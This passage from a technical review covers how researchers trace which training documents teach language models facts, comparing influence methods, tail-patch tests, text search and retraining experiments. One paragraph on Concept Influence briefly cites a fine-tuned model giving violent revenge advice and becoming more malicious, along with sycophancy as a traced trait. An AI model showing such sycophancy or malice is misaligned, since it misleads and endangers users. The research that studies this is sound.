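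Changing the loss mattered more than selecting tokens. It raised TRAK's effect from 8 points to 40 and EK-FAC's from 30 to 44. Keeping only the top ten tokens added just 2 more points for EK-FAC. Yet changing the loss had barely improved TRAK's ability to find documents about invented functions. How well methods find documents that state a fact is therefore a poor guide to which method will choose the documents whose removal does the most damage.

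The gradient methods also lowered accuracy on other facts. With EK-FAC's selection, accuracy fell by 14 points on other facts with the same relations and changed by no more than 4 points on facts with different relations. Yu and colleagues found that some top-ranked examples teach the usual pattern of answers for a relation. For the capital of Poland, these might be examples about the capitals of other countries. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts still fell about three times as much as on the related ones, so the selection was partly specific to the chosen facts.

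Even EK-FAC's selection was not a necessary set for all 50 facts, because the retrained models still answered about 40% of them. The researchers also removed the examples for all 50 facts together, so an example chosen for one fact may have contributed to the loss of another. This makes it hard to tell how many examples any single fact depended on.

### Whether the model already knew the facts

mT5 may have learned many of these facts before fine-tuning began, so these results do not establish that models can learn facts from documents that do not state them. According to Akyürek and colleagues, mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia and therefore the knowledge in FTRACE-TREX. Each retrained model started from the same pretrained mT5, so removing an example from the fine-tuning data did not remove what the model had already learned from similar text.

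The test excluded facts that mT5 answered correctly before fine-tuning, but a model can answer wrongly and still have partly learned a fact. The small mT5 model answered 10.7% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 33.7% afterwards. Suppose it initially gave "Kraków" a probability of 0.30 as the capital of Poland and "Warsaw" 0.25. The test would count the fact as new, although the model had mostly learned it in pretraining and almost any relevant example could raise Warsaw's probability enough to put it first. Akyürek and colleagues warned that right answers might be "close to the surface" in this way. Their own, stricter filter excluded any fact whose right answer was among the model's top three.

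One of their results fits this explanation. For facts the model appeared to learn during fine-tuning, TracIn was better at finding the sentences that state them with gradients from pretraining (0.62) than with gradients from fine-tuning (0.49). They found this surprising. We would expect this result if the model had partly learned the facts during pretraining, but differences in how well TracIn works at each stage could also explain it.

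Prior knowledge could explain both main results of the removal test. If the model had already learned the facts from Wikipedia, deleting the examples that state them would have little effect. Deleting examples about the same relation could have a much larger effect if they had taught the model how to use what it knew, for instance by showing that the answer to a question about a birthplace should be a city and not a country. If so, the gradient methods found the documents that taught the model to use its knowledge, and the documents that originally supplied that knowledge were never among the candidates.

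Labelling errors are another possible explanation, because the labelling was partly automatic and some unlabelled examples may state the facts. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BM25 would probably have found many such examples by their shared names, and removing the examples it selected caused a drop of only 15 points.

The invented functions rule out prior knowledge, but they lack the indirect support that real facts have. Only the documents about f7 connect it with v7, whereas thousands of pages about ministers, embassies and other capitals may help a model learn about Warsaw. To find out whether such pages are enough by themselves, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on pretraining data without the documents that state the fact.

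## Attribution over whole pretraining corpora

A pretraining corpus lacks most of the conditions that made the benchmark tests possible. It can contain hundreds of millions of passages, nobody has marked the ones that state a given fact, and developers can rarely afford to train a large model more than once. Researchers therefore have to score every passage using the finished model, then evaluate the scores without retraining it.

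Adding more candidates can be enough to make an attribution method fail. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on T-REx, a collection of facts paired with the Wikipedia sentences that state them. With about 300 wrong sentences per fact, as in earlier tests, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it fell to 0.001. On average, only 2.5 sentences state a given fact, so if one wrong sentence in a million outscores them, about 20 will rank higher. Chang and colleagues blamed the drop largely on TRAK weighting a whole document by its average token probability, instead of weighting each token separately, and not correcting for the length of the gradient.

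### How TrackStar scores a passage

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar, a method to rank all 365 million passages in C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on C4, going through it twice, so the ranked passages include all of the model's training data.

TrackStar first computes a gradient for each passage and each question. The passage gradient sums the contributions of all the passage's tokens, while the question gradient covers only the answer, such as "USA" in "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

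TrackStar next applies an optimiser correction, because some parameters have steep slopes on almost any text and would otherwise dominate the comparison. The optimiser, which sets the size of each parameter's step during training, keeps a running average of that parameter's squared slope. TrackStar divides each slope by the square root of this average. A slope of 6 becomes 1 for a parameter whose typical slope is 6, while a slope of 0.2 becomes 20 for a parameter whose typical slope is 0.01.

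The corrected gradient still has about 8 billion numbers. At four bytes each, the gradients of 365 million passages would fill roughly 12 million terabytes. TrackStar shortens them by random projection, which replaces the slopes in each gradient with a much smaller set of random mixtures of them. Gradients that point in similar directions still do so, approximately, after the same projection. Chang and colleagues divided the model's layers into eight blocks and treated the attention weights in each block separately from the rest, which gave 16 tables of slopes per passage. They multiplied each table by random matrices on both sides to shrink it to 64 by 64, leaving 65,536 numbers per passage.

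A curvature correction follows. TrackStar builds a matrix R from the products of pairs of gradient components, averaged over many texts, as a substitute for the Hessian. It multiplies both the passage's and the question's gradients by R^(−1/2), so their product contains R⁻¹, which does the job of H⁻¹ in the influence formula. Chang and colleagues found that an R computed from passages alone let through many passages that merely resembled the wording of the questions. They therefore used a mixture,

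R = λ R_questions + (1 − λ) R_passages,

with λ set to 0.99 for C4. All questions about birthplaces end with "was born in the city of:", so their gradients share components that have nothing to do with the person. The mixture reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest directions that the questions have in common.

TrackStar then scales every gradient to unit length, so that a passage doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large. For example, if gradients had only two components and a question's gradient were (1, 0), a long, irrelevant passage with the gradient (3, 40) would have a dot product of 3 with the question, while a short, relevant one with the gradient (2, 0) would have a dot product of 2. After scaling, their scores would be 0.07 and 1.

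The final score is the dot product of the two scaled lists. In full,

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇loss(z) / √V), and score = G(passage) · G(question) / (|G(passage)| |G(question)|),

where V holds the average squared slopes, P is the random projection and the bars stand for length. Because of the scaling, a score no longer estimates how much a passage changed the answer's probability. It only ranks passages.

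Chang and colleagues computed each passage's list once and stored it in an index they could reuse for any later question. The index for C4 took up 87 terabytes. Memory limits ruled out lists longer than 65,536 numbers, though longer lists would probably have improved the rankings, because the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were still rising at that length.

### One more training step

Chang and colleagues devised the tail-patch test to measure influence without retraining. They took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single retrieved passage, and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They did this for each of a method's top ten passages, starting from the same finished model each time, and averaged the results over 5,415 facts. They chose facts of very different frequencies, whose entities appear together in anywhere from one C4 passage to hundreds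 of thousands, so the averages do not describe a typical fact.

The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a neural search model that matches texts by meaning. The last column is in percentage points.

| Passages chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4: BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| C4: Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
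| C4: TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| T-REx: annotated stating sentences | – | – | 0.52 |
| T-REx: BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| T-REx: Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 |
| T-REx: TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but a training step on TrackStar's picks raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as a step on BM25's. On T-REx, TrackStar's picks even raised it more than sentences annotated as stating the fact. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern on T-REx when they reworded the questions in two ways. The pattern also held for first-ranked sentences alone, where TrackStar's raised the probability by 1.90 points and an annotated sentence raised it by 0.89.

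Scaling to unit length made the most difference on C4. With neither scaling nor the curvature correction, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003 and the rise only 0.04 points, partly because long, irrelevant passages took up the top of the rankings. Scaling alone increased these figures to 0.252 and 1.95, and the curvature correction accounted for the remaining improvement.

### Why the tail-patch test is not a test of where the model learned a fact

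The tail-patch test measures what a passage adds at the end of training, when the model has already learned most of what it will learn. In the earlier example of ten documents, the first document raised recall by 0.3, but an eleventh would raise it by less than 0.01. The test would therefore give a very low score to another document of the kind that taught the model the fact. The T-REx data fit this account. Annotated sentences raised the probability of the answer by 1.10 points for facts the model got wrong, but by only 0.32 points for facts it already got right.

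Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a document's past contribution differs from its value as future training data. A document that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it, while another may become useful only after the model has learned something else. They conclude that estimating the effect of one kind of change, such as reweighting a document, does not justify claims about the effect of another, such as removing it.

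The T-REx comparison is also limited because its candidates are Wikipedia sentences, and the model was trained only on C4, so it may never have seen many of them. The higher score for TrackStar's picks shows that some sentences that don't state a fact can make the model more likely to state it, but not that those sentences did so during pretraining.

The test may also favour gradient methods. TrackStar ranks passages by a corrected version of the gradient product, which approximates the effect of one training step on the same finished model. BM25 doesn't use this information. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method closest to the plain product did worst on C4. Chang and colleagues had expected the scaling and the task-specific correction to lower tail-patch scores if anything, since both rank passages that affect the model broadly lower. The scores rose instead, which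 they took as a sign that the corrections remove noise.

Tail-patch scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained on the top 128 examples together and reported the change in log probability, while Chang and colleagues trained on one passage at a time and reported the change in probability.

### What the top-ranked passages contain

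Chang and colleagues grouped TrackStar's top ten passages for each fact by how they related to it. For facts whose entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched one of its entities, for example by containing a person's surname. Across all facts, 62% of the top-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer, as a passage about Warsaw's football clubs would for the question about Poland's capital.

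Partial matches were more common for rare facts, where the model seems to guess from names. When the question was what language Lars Johansson speaks, the top passage was a genealogical note about a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849, who married a Sofia Johansdotter. The names resemble his, but the note doesn't mention Swedish, the right answer, or any other language. Other passages support an answer only through an inference, as with the birthplace in Amsterdam that suggests "Dutch".

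Some passages have only the relation in common with the query. For "Disneyland is named after", whose answer is Walt Disney, TrackStar's top-ranked passage was about a place called Gerlaw and stated twice that it "is named after Robert Gerlaw". The passage contains nothing about Disney, but it shows that a place's name often repeats part of its namesake's, which is enough to get from "Disneyland" to "Disney".

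The rankings also contain noise, some of which seems to come from repeated text. The model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", and one of the top passages for this answer was a website notice that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. Chang and colleagues suspect that such passages rank highly because the gradient adds up over a whole passage, so a weak match repeated often enough scores as highly as a strong one.

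Passages that state the fact became less common again among facts with more than 10,000 shared passages. Gradient saturation may account for part of this drop. Ambiguous questions, such as one asking which country "City" is in, account for some of the rest.

These categories describe what the passages contain, and a plausible link between a passage and an answer does not prove influence. For example, in *MathaMAGICal*, a 2026 study of how a model learns arithmetic, researchers ranked training data by a plain product of gradients at a single point in training. The ranking looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful data and web text among the most harmful, but it did not match the results of retraining. The researchers also planned to test TrackStar, but they set up that run incorrectly and did not repeat it.

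### Do larger models rely more on stating documents?

Chang and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, on the same passages in the same order. TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank on T-REx rose with model size and over the course of training, so the passages with the highest estimated influence became more likely to state the fact. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models learn facts more from passages that state them.

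Alternatively, the estimates may improve because a better model has more orderly gradients, which would make passages that state the fact easier to find even if their true share of the influence stayed the same. Either way, the two measures still differ widely in the largest model, where annotated sentences raise the answer's probability by little more than half as much as the passages TrackStar retrieves.

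Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often the answer to a question appears in the most influential documents. They applied EK-FAC influence functions to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. They asked each model 40 factual questions, chosen so that it answered half of them correctly. Then they searched the top 500 documents for each question using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand.

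They found the answer in the top 500 for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. The two models had different questions, so this does not contradict the trend that Chang and colleagues found. The sets had only 16 questions in common, and the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

The sampling makes the remaining 45% and 70% hard to interpret. Suppose the sample contains one document in 400, and 100 documents in the full corpus state a fact. There is a 78% chance that the sample includes none of them, and then no method could find one. The answers that did appear were often in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the words of an English question could easily miss them.

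Ruis and colleagues also asked questions that required simple mathematics. A document that was influential for one of these questions tended to be influential for others of the same type, while most factual questions had separate sets of influential documents. In the 35-billion-parameter model, influence was also spread over more documents for factual questions than for mathematical ones, the reverse of what Ruis and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a model may need to see the same information many times to memorise it, which would fit the planted-text experiments. But they also warn that this difference may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

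### Searching for exact text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses text matching rather than gradients to find passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It works on OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes that data. For the largest model covered, it searches 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, more than 25 times the size of C4.

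OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the system checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry in the list, then discards the half that can't contain the phrase. Repeating this about 42 times narrows 4.6 trillion entries to one. From each position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their individual tokens are, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by their similarity to the whole conversation. The search took 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens, on a machine without graphics processors and with the index on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

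In one example, the model generated the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace displayed training documents containing the same words. A user can open these documents and judge whether the claim is sound. But for a fact as common as Poland's capital, the same sentence may occur in thousands of documents, and OLMoTrace displays ten of them, chosen at random. Because it searches for exact text, it also misses documents that support the fact in other words.

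Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. They do suggest that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, but call this a heuristic. Chang and colleagues' results give the heuristic limited support, because the documents BM25 retrieved from C4 raised the answer's probability, though much less than TrackStar's did. The technology news site GeekWire reports that researchers at the institute have sometimes traced a model's false claims to false statements in its training data. Liu told the site that such documents "ended up misleading the model", which may be right, but a text match alone cannot establish it.

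### Storage, computation and accuracy

Most methods for ranking training data need at least one extra pass through it. According to *Traceprop* (2026), popular methods that run after training take one pass to compute gradients and, for the more accurate scores, another to estimate curvature. Together these often take more compute than fine-tuning the model did. Traceprop instead records the gradients that training already computes, so it can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

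Researchers then have to choose between storing the gradients and computing them afresh. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that supports both and includes the first public implementation of TrackStar. Researchers can query a stored index with new questions at any time, but it needs a lot of disk space and usually compressed gradients. Computing gradients afresh and scoring each passage as it is processed needs little storage and no compression, but researchers must choose the questions beforehand. Ruis and colleagues used this second method and could fit only about 80 questions in memory.

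*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of a stored index. It starts from tables like TrackStar's 64-by-64 ones and approximates each by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Each table then needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096, a 32-fold saving that would shrink TrackStar's index for C4 from 87 terabytes to about 2.7. Searches are also faster because there is less data to load. In tests with a small model, an existing method called LoGRA took 211 seconds to answer a batch of questions and spent 96% of that time loading gradients from disk.

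On fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, LoRIF reduced LoGRA's storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the time for 1,000 questions from 782 to 36 seconds. The tail-patch score fell from 0.55% to 0.50%. When Li, Le and colleagues used some of the saved space for more detailed gradients, the score rose to 0.99% with 647 gibibytes of storage. They also ran the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. C4 has almost 100 times as many passages, and they say the method still needs to be tested on full pretraining data. LoRIF also still has to compute every gradient in an initial pass.

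TrackStar relies heavily on compression, which reduces accuracy. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data and correlated each method's predictions with the actual results. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached a rank correlation of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates that calculation by dividing training into a few segments, reached 0.39. EK-FAC reached 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18.

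The methods that rank highest are mostly the hardest to use on large corpora. Quirke and colleagues recommend TrackStar for the largest datasets because it stores compressed gradients, while MAGIC requires repeating the training run and saving its intermediate states. TrackStar scored low partly because its gradients were heavily compressed. In Li, Le and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, its correlation was 0.13 with 36 gibibytes of storage and 0.26 with 575. EK-FAC reached 0.39 without compression but took 20 hours to process the queries, compared with about four minutes for the larger TrackStar index. The same check is impractical for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4 because it would take hundreds of pretraining runs.

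Noisy scores for single documents can still be useful when added together. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) applied TrackStar to a sample of OLMo 3's pretraining data and found the scores too noisy to show which parts of the corpus supported which abilities. The researchers therefore summed the scores within 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. The totals showed that the model drew on different kinds of text for questions about social situations than for questions about science. A developer could use this kind of result to learn that encyclopaedia pages about geography matter for capitals, but not to identify which pages to delete.

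### Choosing what to trace

An attribution method also needs a target, and all the methods so far trace the probability of a particular piece of text. That probability depends on the wording of the question as well as on the fact, which is why TrackStar has to suppress the directions that its questions share. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a concept instead of a text. It finds a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and measures how far the activations a(x) on a test input x point in that direction. The influence formula is the same, except that the gradient of v · a(x) replaces the gradient of the loss on an answer.

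In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to material about conspiracy theories, slavery and crime, which is closer to the trait the researchers wanted to trace. It also outperformed ordinary influence functions in their filtering and retraining checks.

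Concept Influence takes about as long to run as ordinary influence functions, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161. A rough version that skips gradients and compares each example's activations with v took 57 seconds. It performed well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed when they did not, as when training on faulty solutions to mathematics problems made a model more malicious in general.

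Kowal and colleagues tested traits that a model had picked up in fine-tuning, and a fact would be harder to isolate this way. A direction for "capital city" would probably lead to pages about Paris and Lima as well as Warsaw, while a direction for Warsaw would bring in pages about its football clubs and airport. To trace the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital, researchers would need a direction that represents that fact separately from everything else the model has learned about Warsaw or Poland.

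## Retraining without the documents: does the fact go away?

The most direct way to test whether a set of documents is necessary for a model to learn a fact is to train a model without them and ask it for the fact. Apart from training, this requires no gradients or Hessian approximation, and it does not assume that the effects of individual documents add up.

Each set of deleted documents requires at least one training run, and several if the researchers want to separate the effect of the deletion from the variation between runs. Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model even twice. Some repeat only a short stretch of the original training, while others train small models from scratch. Most delete the documents behind many facts at once, so one run tests hundreds of facts. This can remove a lot of text. Kandpal and colleagues deleted about 30% of C4 to cover a sample of quiz questions.

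The result also depends on how the researchers chose which documents to remove. If the retrained model can still reproduce a fact, the search may have missed documents that state it, or the remaining documents may support it without stating it. A developer who wants to remove the fact needs to know which explanation is right, because a better search helps only if the first one missed documents.

### Rewriting a stretch of pretraining

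Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2, which comes with its training data in the original order and saved copies of the partly trained models, so they could go back to a saved copy, change the text that came next and train again from there. They repeated stretches of 500 steps for a model with 1 billion parameters and 150 steps for one with 7 billion. All the stretches came from early in training, when the models learned most of the facts in the test.

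For each stretch, they chose facts that the original model had answered wrongly at every earlier check, answered correctly at the end of the stretch, and kept answering correctly for thousands of steps afterwards. This gave them 62 to 367 facts per stretch, covering 12 relations such as capitals and citizenship. They then replaced every document in the stretch that contained both of a fact's names with an unrelated document, nearly always of exactly the same length. They left the rest of the text unchanged and in the same order.

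These replacements changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. When the researchers instead replaced every document that contained either name, the models no longer learned the facts. The replaced documents made up 17.3% to 43.7% of all documents and up to half of the tokens. Accuracy on the other facts in the test barely changed, so the models had not become worse in general.

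Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the text within each stretch of training. The models had already trained on the original text for 1,500 to 3,000 steps and may have come close to learning many of the facts, as mT5 may have done before fine-tuning on FTRACE-TREX. The earlier text can't have been enough by itself, because it remained when the researchers replaced every document containing either name. But what the models learned from it may have faded during a long stretch that mentioned neither name.

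The larger replacement also does not show which of the deleted documents mattered. It removed pages that mention Warsaw without saying it is a capital, but it also removed pages stating the fact that the first search had missed. That search looked for both names as exact strings, so it would have missed "the Polish capital, Warsaw", which does not contain "Poland". The larger replacement also removed the answers themselves. A model that has not encountered the word "Canada" for hundreds of steps will probably become less likely to give it as the answer to any question.

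In a further experiment, the replacement documents expressed the same relation as the deleted ones but did not contain the pair of names. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated replacements, so extra pages about Paris and France did little to make up for missing pages about Warsaw and Poland, at least over a few hundred steps. In another experiment, the researchers moved documents containing both names into an earlier stretch. The models then learned more of the facts early but still missed some, although the original models had learned all of them by the end of the next stretch.

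### Exam questions and search engines

Many exam questions cannot be reduced to a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues chose documents for them with two search methods, BM25 and DPR. DPR is a neural model that compares questions and documents by meaning. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents in the stretch. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on questions that the original models had learned during the stretch.

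| Questions and model size | Original text | Without DPR's documents | Without BM25's documents | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion | 89.8% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8% | 57.1% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7% | 78.0% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8% | 59.4% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
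| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6% | 55.0% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

Models retrained on the original text got 10% to 22% of these questions wrong, even though the original run had answered all of them correctly. No documents had been replaced, so these errors come from noise between runs.

Replacing the documents BM25 retrieved lowered accuracy more than replacing DPR's in every row. GPT-5 also judged that more of BM25's documents contained the answer. Together, these results are some evidence that documents stating a fact matter in pretraining, which the removal test on FTRACE-TREX had put in doubt. Nadkarni and colleagues did not try a gradient method, so we don't know whether replacing documents selected with one would have lowered accuracy more here too.

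Accuracy stayed at least about 20 points above the baseline in every case. Replacing more documents from the same search would probably not have closed the gap, because replacing 2,000 per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference in exploratory runs.

### Training from scratch without the supporting sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so that earlier training text could not affect the results. They trained one 355-million-parameter model on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first among an average of about 32 candidates in three differently worded sentences. Random guessing would pass this test for no more than about one fact in a thousand.

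They tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least 10 sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For each fact that the model knew, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, whether by name, by alias or by a word such as "Polish". They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, because Nadkarni and colleagues had found that removing co-occurrences was not enough. They made an exception for entities that appear in 30,000 or more sentences, since deleting every mention of Europe, for instance, would have changed the corpus too much.

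The deletions removed 0.61% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.20% of those in Wikipedia. New models trained on the remaining text scored only 3.7 percentage points lower for Common Corpus (15.1% instead of 18.8%) and 3.2 points lower for Wikipedia (17.3% instead of 20.5%).

The same procedure had much larger effects on some points of grammar. After Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences containing reflexive pronouns such as "himself", accuracy at choosing the right pronoun fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. English has only a handful of reflexive pronouns, so a simple word search can find nearly every sentence that contains one, but the ways of stating or implying a fact are much harder to list.

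The overall drops in accuracy hide larger changes in which facts the models knew:

| Models that knew the fact | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61 | 398 |
| Only the model trained on all the text | 52 | 261 |
| Only the model trained on the filtered text | 30 | 158 |
| Neither | 458 | 2,404 |

The researchers deleted sentences only for facts that the first models got right, 113 for Common Corpus and 659 for Wikipedia. The second models got 46% and 40% of these wrong, respectively. Overall accuracy fell much less because the first models had already got most of the tested facts wrong, and the second models got 30 and 158 of those right.

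Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the multiple-choice format. If the training text no longer mentions Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to choose "Warsaw" over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A right answer may therefore show only that the model has become less familiar with the wrong options.

Chance could also explain some of the gains. The researchers trained each model only once, and the two models for each corpus went through their text in different orders. Two models that differ only by chance should each know about the same number of facts that the other doesn't. So if chance produced all 158 gains for Wikipedia, it probably produced a similar number of the 261 losses, and the deletions caused only about 100. If interference produced most of the gains, the deletions caused more of the losses. Yu and colleagues' control models on FTRACE-TREX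 also lost some facts, although nothing had been deleted. The counts of 52 and 261 are therefore best read as upper estimates of how many facts depended on the deleted sentences.

The filter must also have missed some supporting text, because aliases and word forms are too varied to list completely, and the exception for frequent entities left many useful sentences in place. If a fact connects two frequent entities, the filter would remove nothing from a passage that names one in the first sentence and the other in the second. Such facts are also among the facts a model is most likely to know.

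A smaller experiment with 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus fits this account. Accuracy dropped by 9.1 points, and of the 73 facts that the first model got right, the second got 40 wrong. A larger corpus may contain more text that supports a fact and escapes the filter. However, the smaller experiment also used a smaller model, with 125 million parameters, and a different set of facts.

It is hard to predict how the results would change with a much larger model. Chang and colleagues' rankings suggest that larger models learn facts more from passages that state them, which would make deleting those passages more effective. But a larger model may be better at working out a fact from indirect evidence.

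### Influence functions and the facts that disappeared

Sindlinger and colleagues used the facts that only the first models had learned to check influence functions on pretraining data. If deleting certain sentences made a fact disappear, a good method should rank some of those sentences highly. They tested a plain comparison of gradients, TrackStar, and K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC. For each fact, the methods ranked the deleted sentences together with five million others chosen at random.

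A sentence's score was its influence on the correct statement minus its influence on the same statement with a wrong answer. For the question about Poland, this would be its influence on "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" minus its influence on "The capital of Poland is Prague". The subtraction should cancel the influence of sentences that merely resemble the wording of the question.

On average, at most 35% of the top ten sentences for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia named both entities. TrackStar performed best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. In K-FAC's top ten for Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences named only one entity and 19% named both. Some of the rest expressed the right relation with a different answer, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" without either entity.

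About 22% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of them named one of the right entities. Sindlinger and colleagues think the fragments rank highly because the methods scale every gradient to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

The low shares do not prove that the methods chose the wrong sentences. The filter also deleted sentences that named only one entity, if it was rare enough. Losing those sentences may have caused the model to lose the fact, but the researchers still counted them as misses when the methods chose them. Such sentences are also far more common than sentences with both names, so they could fill most of the top ten even if their average effect was smaller. And where a fact disappeared by chance, no deleted sentence was responsible, so the methods had nothing to find.

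### Did the search miss the documents?

It is easier to test for missed documents with passages that a model recites word for word, because a computer can find every text that overlaps with a passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025; not the Liu team that built OLMoTrace) ran this test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages.

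Liu and colleagues deleted all exact copies of these 50-token passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the passages word for word. When Liu and colleagues searched the training data for variants of a random sample of these passages, they found near-duplicates of every one.

The next filter was broader and deleted any 50-token stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. After retraining on what was left, the model completed only about 1% of the passages. Those it could still complete after the weaker filters included famous quotations, while those it could complete after the strongest were mostly predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on different text could also complete a larger share of these sequences, so completing them did not depend on any particular document.

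Missed documents therefore explain nearly all of the surviving passages, if we count near-duplicates and overlapping fragments as missed. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts of about 250 tokens that the models had not been trained on, cut them into overlapping pieces and surrounded each piece with random tokens. After fine-tuning on these pieces, some models could complete an original text word for word, although no training example contained more than a short part of it. The researchers designed the examples to produce this effect, but the result shows that a model can assemble a passage that no training document contains.

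Facts have no equivalent of the five-token filter, because two statements of the same fact may have no words in common. Researchers can catch more of these statements only by deleting more text about the entities. This removes missed statements and indirect support together, as in Nadkarni and colleagues' larger replacement, so researchers cannot tell which of them had let the model retain the fact.

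Sindlinger and colleagues' results are harder to explain by missed documents alone. Their filter covered aliases and, for rarer entities, every sentence that named either entity in the fact, yet more than half of the known facts survived. If missed documents were the main reason, most of the surviving facts should involve frequent entities. Surviving facts about rare entities would be better evidence of indirect support, such as a name that suggests someone's nationality.

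There is also direct evidence that models can reconstruct some deleted facts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with retraining without particular Wikipedia articles. The retrained model could still predict some of the facts specific to a removed article, so the paper had to put those facts in a separate category. It suggests that a model can infer them from knowledge shared with other articles, or from the most similar article that remains.

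### Facts that cross from one language to another

A search in one language will miss any statement of a fact in another language. To find out how much this matters, Oji and colleagues continued training an English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed 500 facts from the Persian text to different degrees, but left the English text unchanged. English and Persian use different scripts, so the model could not use shared spellings to connect "Albert Einstein" with his name in Persian.

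The model had 572 million parameters and chose each answer from five similar candidates, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives its accuracy in Persian. The last two columns split the facts by whether each model answered them correctly in English.

| Persian training text | Share of tokens removed | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
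| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences naming both entities | 0.61% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |

Removing random sentences made no clear difference, as long as the researchers kept every sentence that mentioned one of the entities. The drops in the last two rows therefore come from the content of the deleted sentences, not the amount of text lost.

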